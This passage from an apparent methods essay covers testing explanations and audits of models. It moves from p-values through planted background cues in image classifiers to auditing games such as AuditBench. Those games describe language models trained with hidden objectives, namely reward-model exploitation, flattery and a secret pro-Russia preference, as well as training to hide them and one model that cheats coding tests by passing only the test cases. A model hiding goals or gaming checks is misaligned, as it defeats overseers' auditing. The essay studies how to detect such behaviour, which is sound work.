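$$z = \frac{0.01}{0.5/\sqrt{n}} = 0.02\sqrt{n}$$

| Patients | Average test score (z) | Chance of rejecting the model at the 5% level | Typical 95% interval for the gap, in percentage points |
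|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 10% | −2.1 to 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 52% | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 6.3 | Over 99.9% | 0.7 to 1.3 |

The model is equally wrong in every row. Since every model is wrong somewhere, a test with a large enough sample will reject all of them, and a tiny p-value may reflect the size of the sample more than the size of the model's error. A small sample can also leave a large error undetected. If 14 of 20 patients in a small group recover, the gap is 20 points but the p-value is 0.12. An analyst who looked only at p-values would ignore this group and worry about the one-point gap.

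A better approach is to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then compare the interval with it. If the smallest important gap is three points, 1,000 patients are too few to settle the question, while 100,000 are enough to show that the gap is real but unimportant.

Percentage points are not always the right measure of size. Suppose another model gives a machine part a 0.0001 probability of failing when the true figure is 0.01. The gap is again about one point, but there will be 100 failures among 10,000 parts instead of one. The extra loss from predicting q when the truth is p shows the difference:

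$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This comes to 0.0002 per patient and 0.036 per machine part, or about 180 times as much.

The consequences also depend on how people use the model. A doctor who gives extra treatment to anyone whose probability of recovery is below 0.3 will make the same decision at 0.50 and at 0.51. It is therefore worth counting the decisions that would change if the probabilities were right and estimating the value of each change.

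### Planted flaws

Checking a claim about causes is harder, because nobody knows the cause of most failures. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and see whether a method finds it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network sorted 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them into the matching class, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the background.

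Heat maps of important pixels highlighted the backgrounds. But when 54 people used heat maps to judge whether dog-breed classifiers were ready for sale, they were unsure about the ones that relied on a misleading cue. They firmly rejected classifiers trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

A planted flaw is a fair test only if the model has learned it and people can't easily spot it in the data. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues point out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) that some earlier researchers inserted "text" or "video" at random places in film reviews, which made the sentences ungrammatical. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues instead deleted every negative review containing the word "movie" from a data set and trained a classifier on the rest. Its accuracy on test reviews containing that word was 47.5%,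 no better than guessing.

Finding a cue is much easier for someone who already suspects it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. They called a model flawed if adding the cue to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class, and sound if it moved fewer than 10%. On images with the tag, heat maps highlighted it in flawed models but tended to do so in sound models too. On images without the tag, they gave little sign that a model was flawed. The heat maps were also unreliable for the blurred background.

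The researchers then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
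| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the concept scores led people to clearly reject the flawed model, and only when people had been warned. These scores require someone to name the suspicious concept first. When people had no warning, training examples chosen with influence functions made them more doubtful of the flawed model, but equally doubtful of the sound one. In a study that tested only flawed models, this would have looked like a success.

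*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation do this. But even if the explanations of flawed and sound models differ measurably, someone examining a single model has no sound version to compare it with.

### Auditing games

Researchers now run similar tests on language models. In an auditing game, investigators try to discover a behaviour that someone else has trained into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues. Three of the four human teams in that game found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit the system that scored its answers in training. Human teams can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses language model agents as investigators.

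Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one behaviour per copy. They trained each copy either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on documents that described it, then used one of two further kinds of training to make it less likely to disclose the behaviour, which gave 56 models. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

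| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many automatically generated openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Reading summaries of tests by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

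How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These figures measure how often agents find a flaw, not how often their criticisms are right. An agent could make nine false criticisms and still succeed. Every model also had a planted flaw, so the results do not show how often an agent would report a flaw in a sound model. A guess could also be marked wrong even if it described a real fault of the original Llama model.

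Sometimes there may be little for a criticism to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models, using criteria fixed in advance, which only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and more often than an ordinary model did, by a margin whose 95% interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points.

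### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

Training a model on one narrow subject can leave traces that a natural flaw would not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 such models with that of the original models on the first few tokens of unrelated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, agents that also had this information were more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace.

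The same behaviour can be easy or hard to detect depending on how researchers plant it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours by seven methods, adjusting the training so that each version of a behaviour appeared about equally often. They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating those models' answers. Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy Minder and colleagues proposed, did not reliably make detection harder, which suggests that it is not enough.

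Planting a flaw can also make it artificially hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a model that was trained to answer only yes or no about buying cars and no longer gave reasons when asked. An investigator could not learn the rule by asking the model to explain its answers, though a model that had acquired the rule naturally might have revealed it.

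Wang and colleagues also trained 163 medical models with planted biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Among models with a racial bias, a tool that reads internal activity revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those that had kept more of their ability to chat (correlation −0.40). So when planted flaws are unrealistic, an analyst can't correct for this simply by assuming that natural flaws are harder to find.

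### Changing the suspected cause

An analyst can test a claim about a natural failure by changing the supposed cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompts to identify what triggers it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model, had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range. After the system renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

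To build a reliable set of test questions, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points. An agent saw a response and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. The researchers tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. Tools of this kind had helped investigators find planted behaviours, but none of the three improved the agent's predictions.

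Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural one is usually a feature of the prompt. This is more direct evidence that success on planted flaws may not predict success on natural ones, although it covers only failures that a change to the prompt can explain.

Editing an input shows what triggers a failure, but not why the model learned to respond that way. To test a claim about training, the analyst has to change the suspected data or assumption, retrain the model, and see whether the discrepancy disappears. For the spam filter, the analyst could delete spam emails with links until links are equally common in spam and genuine emails.

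Training on less spam will also make the filter less likely to label any email as spam. The analyst should therefore train another filter after deleting the same number of spam emails at random. Suppose the error rate on genuine emails with links falls from 8% to 6% after random deletions, and to 2.5% after deleting only spam with links. This would be good evidence that links were part of the cause. If both kinds of deletion helped equally, it would suggest that the training data just contained too much spam.

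The analyst should train each version several times, because random starting parameters also affect the results. If the standard deviation between runs is one percentage point, then with five runs of each version, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is small enough to distinguish 6% from 2.5%. The analyst should measure the errors on new emails and check that the filter still catches spam.

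Training the filter on the emails it got wrong would be a poor test of what caused the errors, because it would probably reduce them whatever the cause. More generally, a successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis was exactly right. Adding a multiple of |x|, the distance from zero, to the straight line fitted to y = x² gives it a V shape and removes 92% of the squared error. This confirms that the model needed to bend, but not that the data have a corner at zero. Adding x² instead removes all of the error, so comparing repairs can narrow down the cause.

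Retraining a large language model from scratch is too expensive for most researchers. They can run the experiment on a smaller model trained on similar data, but the larger model may have learned something different. If they can only edit prompts, they should limit their claim to what triggers the failure.

### Testing whether people benefit

A correct criticism may still not help the person who receives it. In AuditBench, one model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the test cases. A tool found features in the model related to the format of programming contests, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating.

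In *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021) recommend specifying what an explanation should lead a person to conclude, then testing whether it does. A criticism is usually meant to show where the model will fail or how to repair it, so participants in the test should predict the model's errors on new inputs or choose between repairs.

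Asking people which explanation they find convincing is not enough. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people generally found similar examples more convincing than other explanations. But they warn that someone who sees two red, round objects may think the colour matters when the model is relying on the shape.

A study of criticism examples also needs a control group that sees the same number of randomly chosen examples. The MMD-critic pilot had no such group. Including sound models would show whether a criticism helps people recognise faults or just makes them suspicious of every model.

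Idahl and colleagues argue that studies exaggerate the usefulness of explanations if they show people only inputs affected by the flaw. In their film review dataset, fewer than 3.3% of the test examples contained the word "movie", so someone looking at 20 random reviews would have less than an even chance of seeing the word. Researchers who use their knowledge of the flaw to choose examples have already done much of the critic's work.

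Criticism can also make people overconfident. To measure this, researchers can ask participants how likely each prediction is to be right and compare their answers with the results. They should include some false criticisms to see whether people reject them. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weaker models predict that behaviour but misled stronger ones, because the explanations often contained specific, confident claims that were wrong. Such claims might mislead people too.

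Such a study needs about 350 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct answers at the 5% significance level. It needs more if each participant answers several questions, because one person's answers tend to be alike.

The recent prototype studies with Kannada characters and a simulated racing car meet parts of this standard. Both used tasks that depended on knowing how the model failed, and the racing study also measured confidence. But the racing study's control group saw no examples, so the benefit might have come from seeing any examples of the agent's behaviour.

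### Comparing criticism with attribution

A good test of whether criticism is more useful than attribution would give people both kinds of explanation for the same failures. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) compared influential training examples with heat maps and concept scores, but not with criticism. The study of Kannada characters came closer, but it tested prototypes rather than criticism examples, and the nearest training examples rather than the most influential ones. Nguyen and colleagues knew of no earlier research on attribution that had asked actual users what they needed.

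A direct comparison would need models with several kinds of fault. Some could have wrong labels in their training data, some could lack a term such as x², and some could have no planted fault. Model developers would be the natural participants, since Nguyen and colleagues identified them as the main users of attribution. The researchers would randomly assign each developer to receive criticism, influential training examples, both, or random examples, and give everyone the same time limit.

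The developers would predict the model's errors on new inputs, state their confidence and choose a repair. The researchers would then carry out each repair, retrain the model and count the remaining errors. Attribution should help more when the labels are wrong, and criticism should help more when the model lacks a term. The group given both would show whether people can combine them or are overwhelmed by the extra information. The study should also include some natural failures whose causes the researchers have already confirmed by experiment, because a method that works only on planted flaws would not help developers much.
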